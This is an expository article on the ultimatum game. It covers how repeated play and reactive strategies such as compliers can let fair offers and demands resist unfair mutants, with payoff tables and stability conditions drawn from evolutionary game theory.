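# Can Repeated Interaction Protect Fair Strategies from Unfair Mutants in the Ultimatum Game?

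## The ultimatum game played once, and what it means for a strategy to resist mutants

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, the responder accepts or rejects the split, and the game ends. If the responder accepts, each player takes the agreed share; otherwise, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982. Thousands more have followed, mostly because people playing for real money turn down small offers and go home with nothing, contrary to the predictions of simple theory.

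For simplicity, the sum is set to 1. An offer is then the share the proposer would hand over, and a demand is the smallest share the responder will accept. A proposer who offers 0.3 to a responder who demands 0.2 keeps 0.7. If the responder demands 0.4 instead, both get nothing.

### Two offers and two demands

Evolutionary theorists sometimes study a reduced version, the mini-ultimatum game, in which each offer and each demand is either a high amount h or a low amount l. Here h is 0.5, an equal split, and l is 0.05. A high offer always succeeds, giving the proposer 1−h and the responder h. A low offer succeeds only if the demand is also low, giving the proposer 1−l and the responder l.

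| | Responder demands 0.5 | Responder demands 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 0.5 | proposer 0.5, responder 0.5 | proposer 0.5, responder 0.5 |
| Proposer offers 0.05 | proposer 0, responder 0 | proposer 0.95, responder 0.05 |

The two cells in the top row are identical because a demand is only the minimum a responder will accept. A responder who would have settled for 0.05 still receives the full 0.5 when the proposer offers it, which causes much of the trouble with fairness in this game.

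*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that a naive reading of a game with only two offers, rather than a continuum, is unsatisfactory. It argues that the small game becomes more useful when the analyst relates it explicitly to the full game, which contains a whole family of such two-offer games.

### Equilibrium in the one-shot game

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is strict if every such change leaves that player worse off.

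A low offer paired with a low demand is a strict equilibrium because either player would lose by changing strategy alone. A proposer who raises the offer earns 0.5 instead of 0.95, and a responder who raises the demand earns nothing instead of 0.05.

The fair pair of moves, a high offer with a high demand, is also an equilibrium. A proposer who lowers the offer is rejected and earns 0 instead of 0.5. But a responder who lowers the demand still earns 0.5, so this equilibrium is not strict. The remaining two cells are not equilibria. If the offer is high and the demand is low, the proposer gains by lowering the offer. If the offer is low and the demand is high, either player gains if the proposer raises the offer or the responder lowers the demand.

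The same reasoning applies in the full game, where, as Güth and Kocher note, every split of the sum is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. If the responder refuses everything below some share and the proposer offers exactly that share, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually narrow down these equilibria with subgame perfection, a condition due to Reinhard Selten. Under this condition, each choice must be the best one available when the player makes it, even at points in the game that equilibrium play never reaches. A responder who is offered 0.05 and cares only about money will accept, since rejecting the offer yields nothing. The threat to reject is therefore not credible, and in the mini-game only the low pair is subgame perfect.

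Subgame perfection assumes that players reason ahead. Strategies that spread by imitation or inheritance need no such foresight, and an empty threat can last a long time if nobody tests it. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) made this point against the standard prediction in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. They argued that laboratory behaviour comes from trial and error, and that a separate argument is needed to show that trial and error ends at the low pair.

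### How fair demands erode

In a simple model, a large population of proposers and a large population of responders meet at random for a single round, and strategies that earn more become more common over time. At the start, every proposer offers 0.5 and every responder demands 0.5. One responder then switches to a demand of 0.05. This mutant still earns 0.5 per game, like everyone else, so selection neither favors nor opposes it, and the share of low demands changes only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

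Let s be the share of responders with a low demand. A proposer who makes the low offer earns 0.95 with probability s and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.95s, while the high offer always earns 0.5. The low offer therefore earns more on average when s exceeds (1−h)/(1−l), which here is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. At s = 0.4 the low offer averages 0.38 and disappears, while at s = 0.6 it averages 0.57 and spreads.

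Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) derived this threshold in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, using a model where each player takes both roles. They also found that the drift is biased toward lower demands. Whenever some proposers make low offers, responders with low demands collect 0.05 from each of them, while responders with high demands collect nothing. Each low-offering mutant therefore lowers demands a little before it dies out, and nothing in the model raises them again. Given enough time, the population crosses the threshold and ends with low offers and low demands.

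The push is weak, though. In the replicator equation, a standard model of this kind of growth, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average. Suppose nearly all responders demand 0.5 and 1 per cent of proposers suddenly start making low offers. Under this equation, the low offers die away after raising the ratio of low to high demands by about 0.1 per cent.

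In simulations by Gale and colleagues, players divide a pie of 40 units, and some fraction of each population keeps picking up strategies at random. When low offers are rare, accepting them has only a slight advantage, which this noise among responders can outweigh. Enough responders then go on rejecting low offers to keep them unprofitable. With 1 per cent noise on both sides, the most common offer settled at 7 units. It settled at 9 when the responders were ten times as noisy as the proposers, and fell to the minimum of 1 when the proposers were a hundred times as noisy as the responders. Even an offer of 9 gives the responder little more than a fifth of the pie, well short of half.

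### Evolutionary stability, for one population and for two

Evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, defines exactly what it means for a strategy to resist mutants. It applies to a single population whose members all face the same situation. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant M, either S earns more against S than M does, or both earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. A stable strategy drives out any mutant that is rare enough.

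The mini-game fits this definition if each player acts once as proposer and once as responder and adds up the two payoffs. Two fair players, who offer and demand 0.5, earn 1 each. An outright unfair mutant, who offers and demands 0.05, earns only 0.5 against a fair player, because the fair player rejects its offer. The fair strategy resists this mutant, but not one who offers 0.5 and would accept 0.05. Both players earn 1 in every pairing of these two types, so neither type gains an advantage, and the fair strategy therefore fails the test. The outright unfair mutant does well only after the second mutant has become common.

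The low strategy resists all three mutants. Against a population that offers and demands 0.05, it earns 1, while a mutant earns 0.95 with a low offer and a high demand, 0.55 with a high offer and a low demand, and 0.5 with a high offer and a high demand.

In many settings the roles are fixed, as between employers and workers, so proposers and responders form separate populations. The test then applies to a pair of strategies, one for each population. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a mutant in this setting never plays against other mutants of its own population. A mutant responder who earns the same as resident responders against the resident proposers keeps doing so until a different kind of proposer appears, so the second half of the one-population definition can do little to break the tie. Selten proved in 1980 that in such games a pair is evolutionarily stable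 if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

Later authors loosened or rearranged the definition. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, sort the proposals by how they combine the two populations. Some require the residents to earn more than the mutants in both populations, others compare the summed payoffs, and a version due to Ross Cressman requires only that the residents do better in at least one population. If x̂ and ŷ are the resident proposers and responders, Cressman's condition is that for every nearby mixture (x, y), either x̂ earns more than x against y, or ŷ earns more than y against x.

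This condition looks lenient, and whether the fair pair of moves meets it depends on which mutants count. If a few low-offering proposers and a few low-demanding responders appear together, the condition holds, because nearly all the low offers are rejected and the resident proposers earn more than the mutants. If the low-demanding responders appear alone, the condition fails, because there are no mutant proposers for the residents to outearn and both kinds of responder earn 0.5. Cressman counted such one-sided mutants. Dubey and colleagues show that only strict equilibria qualify when these mutants count, which leads back to Selten's result.

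They also connect the definitions to how a population changes over time. Under the replicator equation, a population near a strict equilibrium returns to it. Near an equilibrium that is not strict, the population at best stays close, and some paths end at a different point nearby. A single small disturbance therefore does little harm to the fair pair, but the damage from a long series of them adds up.

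Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, adopt Cressman's condition and also find that, in the one-shot game, the low pair is evolutionarily stable and the fair pair is not. For the fair pair to pass this test, a responder who lowers their demand must get a lower payoff than one who doesn't, instead of the same payoff.

### What people do, and explanations that need no repetition

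Human players behave very differently from the low pair. In one-shot experiments proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent on average, according to Güth and Kocher, and the equal split is the most common single offer. Responders almost always accept it. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and is close to zero for offers below 20 per cent, while Nowak and colleagues report that about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. Given those rejections, an offer of 40 or 50 per cent also earns a proposer the most, so a generous offer alone is weak evidence about the proposer's motives and is easier to explain than the rejections.

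Perhaps people don't treat the game as a single encounter. Nowak and colleagues mention this possibility, since most human dealings repeat, and Gale and colleagues likewise suspect that subjects bring habits from everyday bargaining. Other explanations don't require the same two players to meet again. Nowak and colleagues found that fair demands can spread through reputation, when proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted from others. Another explanation is spatial structure. Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000), in *The spatial ultimatum game*, studied players who interact with their neighbours, and Zhang (2013), in *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, credits them with showing that play on a ring or a lattice can evolve to much fairer outcomes than play in random encounters.

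A third explanation is chance. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players, each with an offer and a demand between 0 and 1. Everyone played everyone else in both roles. Then one player, picked at random, died, and another reproduced with a probability that rose with its payoff. The intensity of selection set how steeply that probability rose. Some offspring were mutants, with an offer and a demand drawn at random from the whole range. When selection was neither very weak nor very strong, average offers were between 0.3 and 0.5 and average demands between 0.2 and 0.35, the ranges typical of experiments.

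Rand and colleagues explain the result by how often mutants arise. If mutants are so rare that at most two strategies are ever present together, a strategy succeeds by out-earning one rival at a time. A player who offers and demands 0.4 out-earns one who offers and demands 0.3, because the 0.4 offer is accepted and leaves its maker 0.6, while the 0.3 offer is rejected. Weighing the number of rivals a strategy beats against the margin of each win, they calculated that under very weak selection the most common strategy offers and demands one third. If mutants are so frequent that all strategies are present at once, the best strategy is to offer a half and demand nothing. Between these extremes, offers exceed demands and both stay above zero, as they do in the laboratory. Rand and colleagues also ran an experiment with 140 people recruited online. Those who found it unclear which people around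 them were successful, a stand-in for weak selection, both offered and demanded more.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that mutation is the main reason demands stay above zero. A mutant drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1 has an average demand of 0.5. Selection holds demands far below that, so mutation keeps raising them. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ from their parents by at most 0.1, offers and demands fell, and only much weaker selection brought them back to experimental levels. That match is weak evidence for the model. Without selection the averages drift to 0.5, so some intensity of selection will produce any average between 0 and 0.5. Their last objection is the most damaging, because it concerns the whole distribution of demands. In the models of Rand and colleagues and of Gale and colleagues, the most common demand should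 be zero and higher demands should be steadily rarer, but experiments do not find this pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an adequate model needs some way for rejecting an offer to benefit whoever rejects it.

### From one round to many

Repeated play with the same partner is an obvious candidate for that route. A responder who rejects a low offer gives up 0.05 now but gets 0.5 in the next round if the proposer reacts by raising the offer. Whether rejecting is worthwhile depends on how likely a next round is and how the proposer reacts, so models of repeated play need to describe both.

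The continuation probability δ is the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), which is two when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9. Mandal and colleagues score a strategy by dividing its expected total payoff by this number, which keeps the scores on the same scale as the one-shot payoffs.

Players react to each other through reactive strategies, rules that set a player's next move by the partner's last move alone. Three probabilities define each rule: the probability of playing high in the first round, after the partner played high, and after the partner played low. Leaving out chance gives four simple rules for each role. Always-high and always-low ignore the partner. A complier starts high and then copies the partner's last move, while an anti-complier starts high and then does the opposite. Both players move at the same time, so the responder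 sets each demand before seeing that round's offer.

When a complier proposer plays an anti-complier responder, their moves repeat every four rounds. In the first round, both open high and split the sum equally. In the second, the proposer copies the high demand and offers 0.5 again, while the responder answers the high offer by lowering its demand, so the split is still equal. In the third, the proposer copies the low demand and offers 0.05, the responder's demand stays low, and the proposer takes 0.95. In the fourth, the proposer offers 0.05 again, but the responder answers the previous low offer by demanding 0.5, so both get nothing.

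Other pairings produce a high offer and a high demand in every round, and these are the fair pairs. Each round looks the same as the fair pair of moves in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game a responder who lowers its demand, or a proposer who lowers its offer, may provoke a reaction. The question is whether these reactions are enough for a fair pair to drive out unfair mutants, and for which values of δ.

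## How future rounds can repay the rejection of a low offer

In the standard ultimatum game, the responder sees the offer before answering it. Suppose both players are far-sighted, meaning that each wants the largest expected total payoff over all rounds and works out how the other will react. A responder who is offered 0.05 may then do better by rejecting it if the two are likely to meet again. This effect of expected later rounds on the best choice now is called the shadow of the future.

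The argument has four premises: rejecting the offer costs the responder 0.05 now, the proposer's later offers depend on the response, later rounds are likely enough to matter, and the better offers in those rounds are worth more, in expectation, than the 0.05.

Whether a responder gains by rejecting a low offer depends mostly on how the proposer reacts. If the proposer would keep offering 0.05 regardless, or would return to 0.5 anyway, the responder loses 0.05 by rejecting and gains nothing. But a far-sighted proposer has a selfish reason to react, because against a responder who will reject every low offer, a low offer earns the proposer nothing and a high offer earns 0.5. Rejection therefore works only if the proposer believes that more rejections would follow.

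### How likely the next round must be

Suppose the game has two possible offers, a low offer l and a high offer h, and continues after each round with probability δ. Suppose also that accepting one low offer leads to low offers in every later round, while rejecting it leads to high offers in every later round. A responder who accepts earns l now and in each later round, an expected total of l/(1−δ). A responder who rejects earns nothing now and h in each later round, an expected total of δh/(1−δ). Rejecting is at least as good when δh ≥ l, or δ ≥ l/h. With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, a continuation probability of 0.1 is enough, and the game then lasts only about 1.1 rounds on average.

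The required δ is this low partly because a single refusal is assumed to be enough to bring high offers. If the proposer gives way only after k refusals in a row, the condition becomes δᵏh ≥ l, so three refusals require a δ of at least 0.46 and ten require 0.79. A refusal might also fail. Suppose one refusal brings high offers with probability p, and otherwise the low offers continue and the responder accepts them. Giving up 0.05 is then worthwhile if p is at least 0.11 when δ is 0.5, but only about 0.012 when δ is 0.9, so a longer expected relationship justifies refusing for a smaller chance of high offers.

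A proposer who can offer any amount is harder for a responder to deal with. If the responder is holding out for 0.5, the proposer can offer 0.49, and the responder gives up nearly ten times as much by refusing that as by refusing 0.05.

Let s be the share the responder is holding out for. The proposer offers s in every round until the responder accepts something smaller, and offers l in every round after that. The hardest offer to refuse is one just below s. Accepting it brings almost s now and l in each later round, a total of about s + δl/(1−δ). Refusing it brings nothing now and s in each later round, a total of δs/(1−δ). Multiplying both totals by 1−δ shows that refusing is at least as good when δs ≥ (1−δ)s + δl, which rearranges to

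δ ≥ s/(2s−l).

For s = 0.5 and l = 0.05, this is about 0.53, or a little over two expected rounds. At δ = 0.3, the responder would still refuse any offer up to 0.19 but accept 0.2, and a proposer who knew this would offer 0.2 instead of 0.5.

When the condition holds, every threat in this arrangement is credible. Once the responder has accepted less than s, the two players repeat the subgame-perfect outcome of the one-shot game, so neither gains by departing from it. Until then, the responder does best to refuse anything smaller than s, because accepting it would mean losing later offers of s, and the proposer does best to offer s. Both conditions on δ are calculated from the payoffs under particular rules for later offers, and other rules would give different numbers.

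Patience can also help a stubborn proposer. A proposer who keeps offering 0.05 gives up a sure 0.5 in the round when the responder refuses, but earns 0.95 in every later round if the responder then gives in. In that case, holding out earns the proposer more when δ(1−l) exceeds 1−h. This means δ must be above (1−h)/(1−l), a fraction that also matters in the evolutionary model of Mandal and colleagues. The threshold is again about 0.53 here, but it matches the responder's threshold only because h is one half. Above that value, each player would gain by outlasting the other, and δ alone does not determine who gives in.

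### The argument's origin in the prisoner's dilemma

The phrase "shadow of the future" comes from research on cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published "The evolution of cooperation" in *Science* in 1981, and Axelrod's book of the same name followed in 1984. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, summed up their conclusion that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge among egoists and remain stable if the shadow of the future is long enough.

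Their example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Axelrod's version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated play. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Compliers in the repeated ultimatum game follow the same rule with offers and demands.

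Against tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while a player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round. Always cooperating earns at least as much overall when δ is at least 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, and deterring this requires δ to be at least 2/3.

Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that cooperation is stable only if players have a large enough chance of meeting again and do not discount the next meeting too heavily. A single δ can combine both factors. If another round follows with probability 0.9, and a player values a payoff in the next round at 80 per cent of the same payoff now, the δ in the formulas is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Axelrod's best-known case is the trench warfare of the First World War, where soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as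 long as the other side did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so either side could retaliate against the people who had broken the understanding.

Retaliation is harder in the ultimatum game than in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects against a defector earns 1 instead of 0, so retaliating immediately raises their payoff. But a responder who rejects a low offer earns 0 instead of 0.05, and only later offers can make up the loss.

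### Why a known last round undoes the argument

Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten a refusal cannot affect any later offer, so the responder accepts 0.05, and the proposer, who foresees this, offers 0.05. In round nine both players know that the next offer will be 0.05 whatever happens, so the responder again gains nothing by refusing. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts it in all ten. Axelrod describes the same result in the prisoner's dilemma and concludes that cooperation needs an indefinite or unknown number of rounds. With a constant δ, another round is always possible, so backward induction has no last round to start from.

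However, Binmore objects in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?* that backward induction requires players to maximise their earnings, know this about each other, and keep believing it despite any contrary evidence during play. A proposer who sees the responder reject money in round one would have to treat the rejection as a mistake that reveals nothing about round two. Binmore also notes that experienced subjects in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas mostly cooperate until the closing rounds.

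David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained this pattern in 1982 by showing that such behaviour can be optimal for selfish players if a tiny fraction of the population always plays tit for tat. A selfish player then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player for most of the game.

The same idea gives responders a reason to build a reputation for toughness. Suppose the proposer thinks there is a small chance that the responder is tough, meaning they reject every low offer. An ordinary responder who accepts a low offer reveals that they are not tough and receives low offers from then on, while one who rejects it may still be taken for tough.

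In the two-offer game with a known number of equally weighted rounds, the more rounds remain, the smaller the chance of a tough responder needed to justify a high offer. In the last round, a low offer earns 0.95 from an ordinary responder and nothing from a tough one, so the high offer is better only if the chance of toughness is above 9/19, or about 0.47. With two rounds left, a chance of 0.22 is enough, because some ordinary responders would also refuse a low offer to protect their reputation. Each extra round multiplies the threshold by 9/19, so with ten rounds left it is about 0.06 per cent. A proposer who puts the chance of toughness at 1 per cent makes high offers until six rounds remain, whether the game has 20 rounds or 100.

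This calculation depends on which type the players have in mind. If the responder suspects that the proposer might be someone who never raises an offer, an ordinary proposer can exploit that suspicion in the same way, and so has a reason to keep offering 0.05.

### The folk theorem and the many splits it allows

In the early 1950s, several game theorists independently worked out which outcomes self-interested players can sustain in a repeated game. Nobody knew whom to credit, so the result became known as the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, every outcome that meets two conditions is an equilibrium of the repeated game. First, the outcome must be feasible, meaning that some sequence of moves produces its average payoffs. Second, it must give each player more than their minimax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when the other tries to keep that player's earnings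 as low as possible.

In the proof, the players follow a sequence of moves that produces the outcome, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player to the minimax payoff forever. A patient player will not give up a higher long-run income for a one-time gain. This "grim" punishment is harsher than most real punishments. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, observes that it occurs among traders in the Antwerp diamond market, who exclude anyone they suspect of cheating, but that people who know each other well usually punish mildly, with a cooler greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away.

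The theorem rules out very little in the full ultimatum game. A proposer can offer nothing and a responder can refuse everything, so both minimax payoffs are zero and patient players can sustain almost any split. The range of outcomes is narrower in the two-offer game, because responders always accept the high offer and the proposer is therefore guaranteed 0.5. The responder's average share can still lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5. For example, if the proposer makes the high offer in two rounds out of three, the responder averages 0.35. An equal split is the responder's best outcome only because this version of the game leaves out larger offers.

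The condition δ ≥ s/(2s−l) also does not favor the equal split. With l = 0.05, a responder can hold out for 0.9 when δ is at least 0.51, slightly less than the 0.53 needed to hold out for half. Holding out for 0.1 requires a δ of at least 0.67, because that demand is so close to the punishment.

Since every split is already a Nash equilibrium outcome of the one-shot game, the basic folk theorem adds little here. Repetition matters because it can make the threat to reject credible. Rasmusen points out that versions of the theorem differ in how they define outcomes and equilibria. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* applies a version to unequal players that covers subgame-perfect equilibria, in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out. Under this version too, sufficiently patient players can sustain very unequal splits as well as equal ones.

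### Fairness as a way to choose an equilibrium

Neither patience nor efficiency can determine which split the players reach. In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, Binmore accepts as robust one of Axelrod's claims, that evolutionary simulations of repeated games normally lead to efficient outcomes, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. But every accepted split of a fixed sum is efficient, whether the responder gets 0.05 or 0.95.

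Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to choose among equilibria. Early foraging bands had no leaders to impose a choice, and any solution was better than none, so people came to share norms about who gets what, much as the French share the custom of driving on the right. In his theory, a fair division is the one people would agree on if they did not know which position they would occupy, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Each person's gain is proportional to a "social index" that depends on the culture and the context, so the proposer and responder get equal shares only if they have the same index. The norm works only because the players can enforce it themselves. A responder who could not refuse an offer would have no way to make the proposer follow the norm, however widely people shared it.

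In his reply to Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden agreed that fairness norms are products of social evolution but doubted that people work out hypothetical bargains. Drivers at a crossroads give way to whoever arrived first because they expect other drivers to do the same. Sugden suggests that such a rule spreads because it is easy to learn and carries over to new situations. Equal division has the same advantages, and two strangers can apply it without comparing their needs or status. Sugden's simpler account may therefore be enough to explain fairness in the ultimatum game.

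Binmore also uses the repeated-game view to explain one-shot experiments. He argues that inexperienced subjects play the equilibrium that their society plays in everyday life. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot, with the Orma of Kenya, her assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Capraro (2019) generalises the idea in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, proposing that people acting on intuition play an equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, which may be repeated, while people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the game in front of them.

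If fair play is a habit formed in repeated dealings, practice against a series of strangers should gradually eliminate it. According to Binmore, this happens in public goods games, where about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing, but not in the ultimatum game, where the equal split remains the most common offer. He explains the difference by arguing that learning in the ultimatum game should be extremely slow, and cites a simulation in which play stayed near its starting point for about 60,000 periods. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but it also means that a ten-round laboratory session can provide little evidence against it.

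### Why an equilibrium may be out of evolution's reach

The existence of a fair equilibrium does not show that a population would reach it. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* argues that repetition makes cooperation feasible, but that repetition alone is not enough to predict which behaviour people will adopt. Far-sighted players can work out that refusing a low offer is worthwhile, but a population that changes by imitation or inheritance needs each step to immediately raise, or at least not lower, the payoff of those who take it.

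Suppose every proposer offers 0.05 in every round, whatever the responder does. A mutant responder who refuses these offers earns nothing, while the others collect 0.05 each time. The mutant gains by refusing only if some proposers already respond to refusals by raising their offers. Yet while every responder accepts 0.05, a proposer who would raise offers after a refusal earns the same as one who would not. Axelrod found a similar obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone cooperator among defectors does badly, and argued that small clusters of reciprocators could overcome it if they met each other often enough.

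A population that is already fair can still lose its willingness to refuse low offers. While every offer is 0.5, responders who would accept less earn just as much, so that willingness can disappear by the same neutral drift as in the one-shot game, however large δ is. Binmore writes that Nash equilibria are evolutionarily stable because a process that favours higher payoffs stops when it reaches one, but he adds in a footnote that biologists seldom worry about the small print on alternative best replies. It matters in the ultimatum game because accepting low offers is such a reply when nobody makes them. In the standard game, proposers see only that the responder accepted 0.5, so they cannot detect the change until one of them tries a low offer. Mandal and colleagues instead let proposers react to the responder's demand itself, so a responder who lowers it can lose income in the next round.

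## Which fair pairs resist which unfair mutants

In Mandal and colleagues' model, each role has four simple reactive strategies, which makes sixteen possible pairings. Always-low opens with a low move, and the other three open high.

The four fair pairings are those in which each player is either always-high or a complier. Both strategies open high and never answer a high move with a low one, so players in all four pairs make the same moves and earn 0.5 per round. The pairs differ only in how their players would react to a low move, which no resident makes.

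The unfair mutants are the three pairs that settle into low offers and low demands. Two always-low players do this from the first round. An always-low proposer and a complier responder reach it in the second round, after the responder's opening demand of 0.5 causes one rejection. A complier proposer and an always-low responder also reach it in the second round, after one generous offer. Testing each fair pair against each unfair pair gives twelve contests.

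### Payoffs over a whole game

A strategy's score is its expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds. This equals a weighted average of its payoffs in each round, where round t has weight (1−δ)δᵗ⁻¹. The first round has weight 1−δ, and all later rounds together have weight δ. These two weights are enough to calculate most of the scores below, because play changes only once, after the first round.

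| Proposer | Responder | Play | Scores (proposer; responder) | At δ = 0.3 | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-high or complier | always-high or complier | high offer, high demand throughout | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| always-high | always-low | high offer, low demand throughout | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| complier | always-low | one high offer, then low offers, all accepted | 0.5 + 0.45δ; 0.5 − 0.45δ | 0.635; 0.365 | 0.905; 0.095 |
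| always-low | always-high | low offers, all rejected | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| always-low | complier | one low offer rejected, later ones accepted | 0.95δ; 0.05δ | 0.285; 0.015 | 0.855; 0.045 |
| always-low | always-low | low offers, all accepted | 0.95; 0.05 | 0.95; 0.05 | 0.95; 0.05 |

In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) call it "spiteful" when the proposer makes a low offer and the responder demands a high one, because both players give up money. An always-low proposer and an always-high responder do this in every round.

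Pairings with an anti-complier take more work, since play can go round in a cycle. The four-round cycle of a complier proposer and an anti-complier responder, already described, pays the players as follows:

| Round | Offer | Demand | Proposer earns | Responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

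The weights of rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on add up to 1/(1+δ+δ²+δ³), and each later position in the cycle has δ times the weight of the one before. The proposer's score is therefore (0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.95δ²)/(1+δ+δ²+δ³), and the responder's is the same expression with 0.05 in place of 0.95. At δ = 0.3 the proposer scores 0.519 and the responder 0.462. At δ = 0.9 they score 0.5 and 0.288. For any δ, the responder would have done better to demand 0.5 throughout.

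Mandal and colleagues use a general formula that also covers strategies with probabilities between 0 and 1. They treat play as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with the four combinations of offer and demand as its states. The weighted share of rounds spent in each state is (1−δ)σ⁰(I−δM)⁻¹, where σ⁰ lists the probabilities of the four states in the first round, M holds the transition probabilities between states, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these shares by the one-round payoffs gives the scores.

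### What the stability condition requires here

Each contest allows only two strategies per role, the resident's and the mutant's. Cressman's condition includes mutants that appear in only one role, so the fair pair needs a strict advantage in both roles. If it only tied with the mutant in one role, and there were no mutants in the other, nothing in the other role could make up for the tie. A strict advantage in both roles is also sufficient, because few enough mutants change scores too little to reverse it.

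So each contest depends on whether the mutant proposer earns less than the resident proposer when playing the resident responder, and whether the mutant responder earns less than the resident responder when playing the resident proposer. The residents always earn 0.5, so we only need to calculate the mutants' scores.

### A complier proposer with an always-high responder

A proposer who always offers 0.05 earns 0 against an always-high responder, while the resident complier earns 0.5. This is the largest possible advantage for the resident proposer.

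When a mutant responder who always demands 0.05 meets a complier proposer, the proposer offers 0.5 in the first round and the mutant accepts, so it loses nothing in that round. After seeing the low demand, the proposer offers 0.05 from the second round on, and the mutant loses h−l in each later round. These rounds have a total weight of δ, so the mutant scores δ(h−l) less than the resident, which is 0.135 less at δ = 0.3 and 0.405 less at δ = 0.9.

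Both comparisons are strict whenever δ is above 0, which is why Mandal and colleagues find that this fair pair resists the always-low pair at every continuation probability. In the one-shot game, the fair pair of moves failed because a responder could lower the demand without reducing their payoff. Here, a responder who lowers the demand against the complier proposer earns less, and a proposer who makes low offers to the always-high responder earns nothing from them.

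The result also holds for mutants with longer memories or more elaborate rules than the four simple strategies. A proposer who ever offers 0.05 to an always-high responder gets nothing in that round and cannot make up the loss later, because the responder's demands never change. A responder who ever demands 0.05 from a complier proposer is offered 0.05 in the next round, if there is one. Responders cannot earn more than 0.5 in a round, so they cannot make up this loss either. Only mutants that play high in every round against the residents avoid a loss.

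The scores also determine how common always-low players must be to earn more than residents. At δ = 0.3, always-low proposers do so only when more than 61 per cent of responders are always-low, and always-low responders only when more than 73 per cent of proposers are. At δ = 0.9, these thresholds rise to 92 and 89 per cent. If both shares are below their thresholds, always-low players earn less than residents in both roles and decline. A longer expected game therefore makes this pair harder to dislodge, which is consistent with the shadow-of-the-future argument.

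### Why two compliers are stable only in short games

When the responder is a complier too, the responder comparison is unchanged, because a complier proposer treats a low demand the same way regardless of the other responders. The proposer comparison changes because a complier responder opens with a demand of 0.5, sees the low offer, and demands 0.05 from then on. The always-low proposer earns nothing in the first round and 0.95 in every later round, for a score of 0.95δ. The resident proposer scores 0.5.

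The double-complier pair therefore resists always-low mutants only when δ(1−l) is less than 1−h, or

δ < (1−h)/(1−l).

With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, the critical value of δ is about 0.526, which corresponds to an expected 2.1 rounds. The low-offering mutant scores 0.285 at δ = 0.3 and loses to the residents, but it scores 0.855 at δ = 0.9 and spreads. Over the ten rounds expected at δ = 0.9, the mutant's expected total is 8.55, compared with 5 for the resident.

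The fraction (1−h)/(1−l) is also the share of low-demanding responders above which low offers earn more than fair ones in the one-shot game. In both cases, a proposer compares a sure 0.5 with 0.95 received only when a low offer is accepted. In the one-shot game, the acceptance rate is the share of responders who accept a low offer. Against a complier, it is the weighted share of rounds in which the same responder accepts one, which is δ because the complier refuses only in round one.

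The critical value of δ depends on the two amounts. If the low offer were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the mutant would gain less from each accepted offer, and the double-complier pair would stay stable up to δ = 0.625. With a low offer of 0.4, it would stay stable up to δ = 0.83, which corresponds to an expected length of six rounds. As the low offer approaches zero, the critical value falls towards 0.5, an expected length of two rounds.

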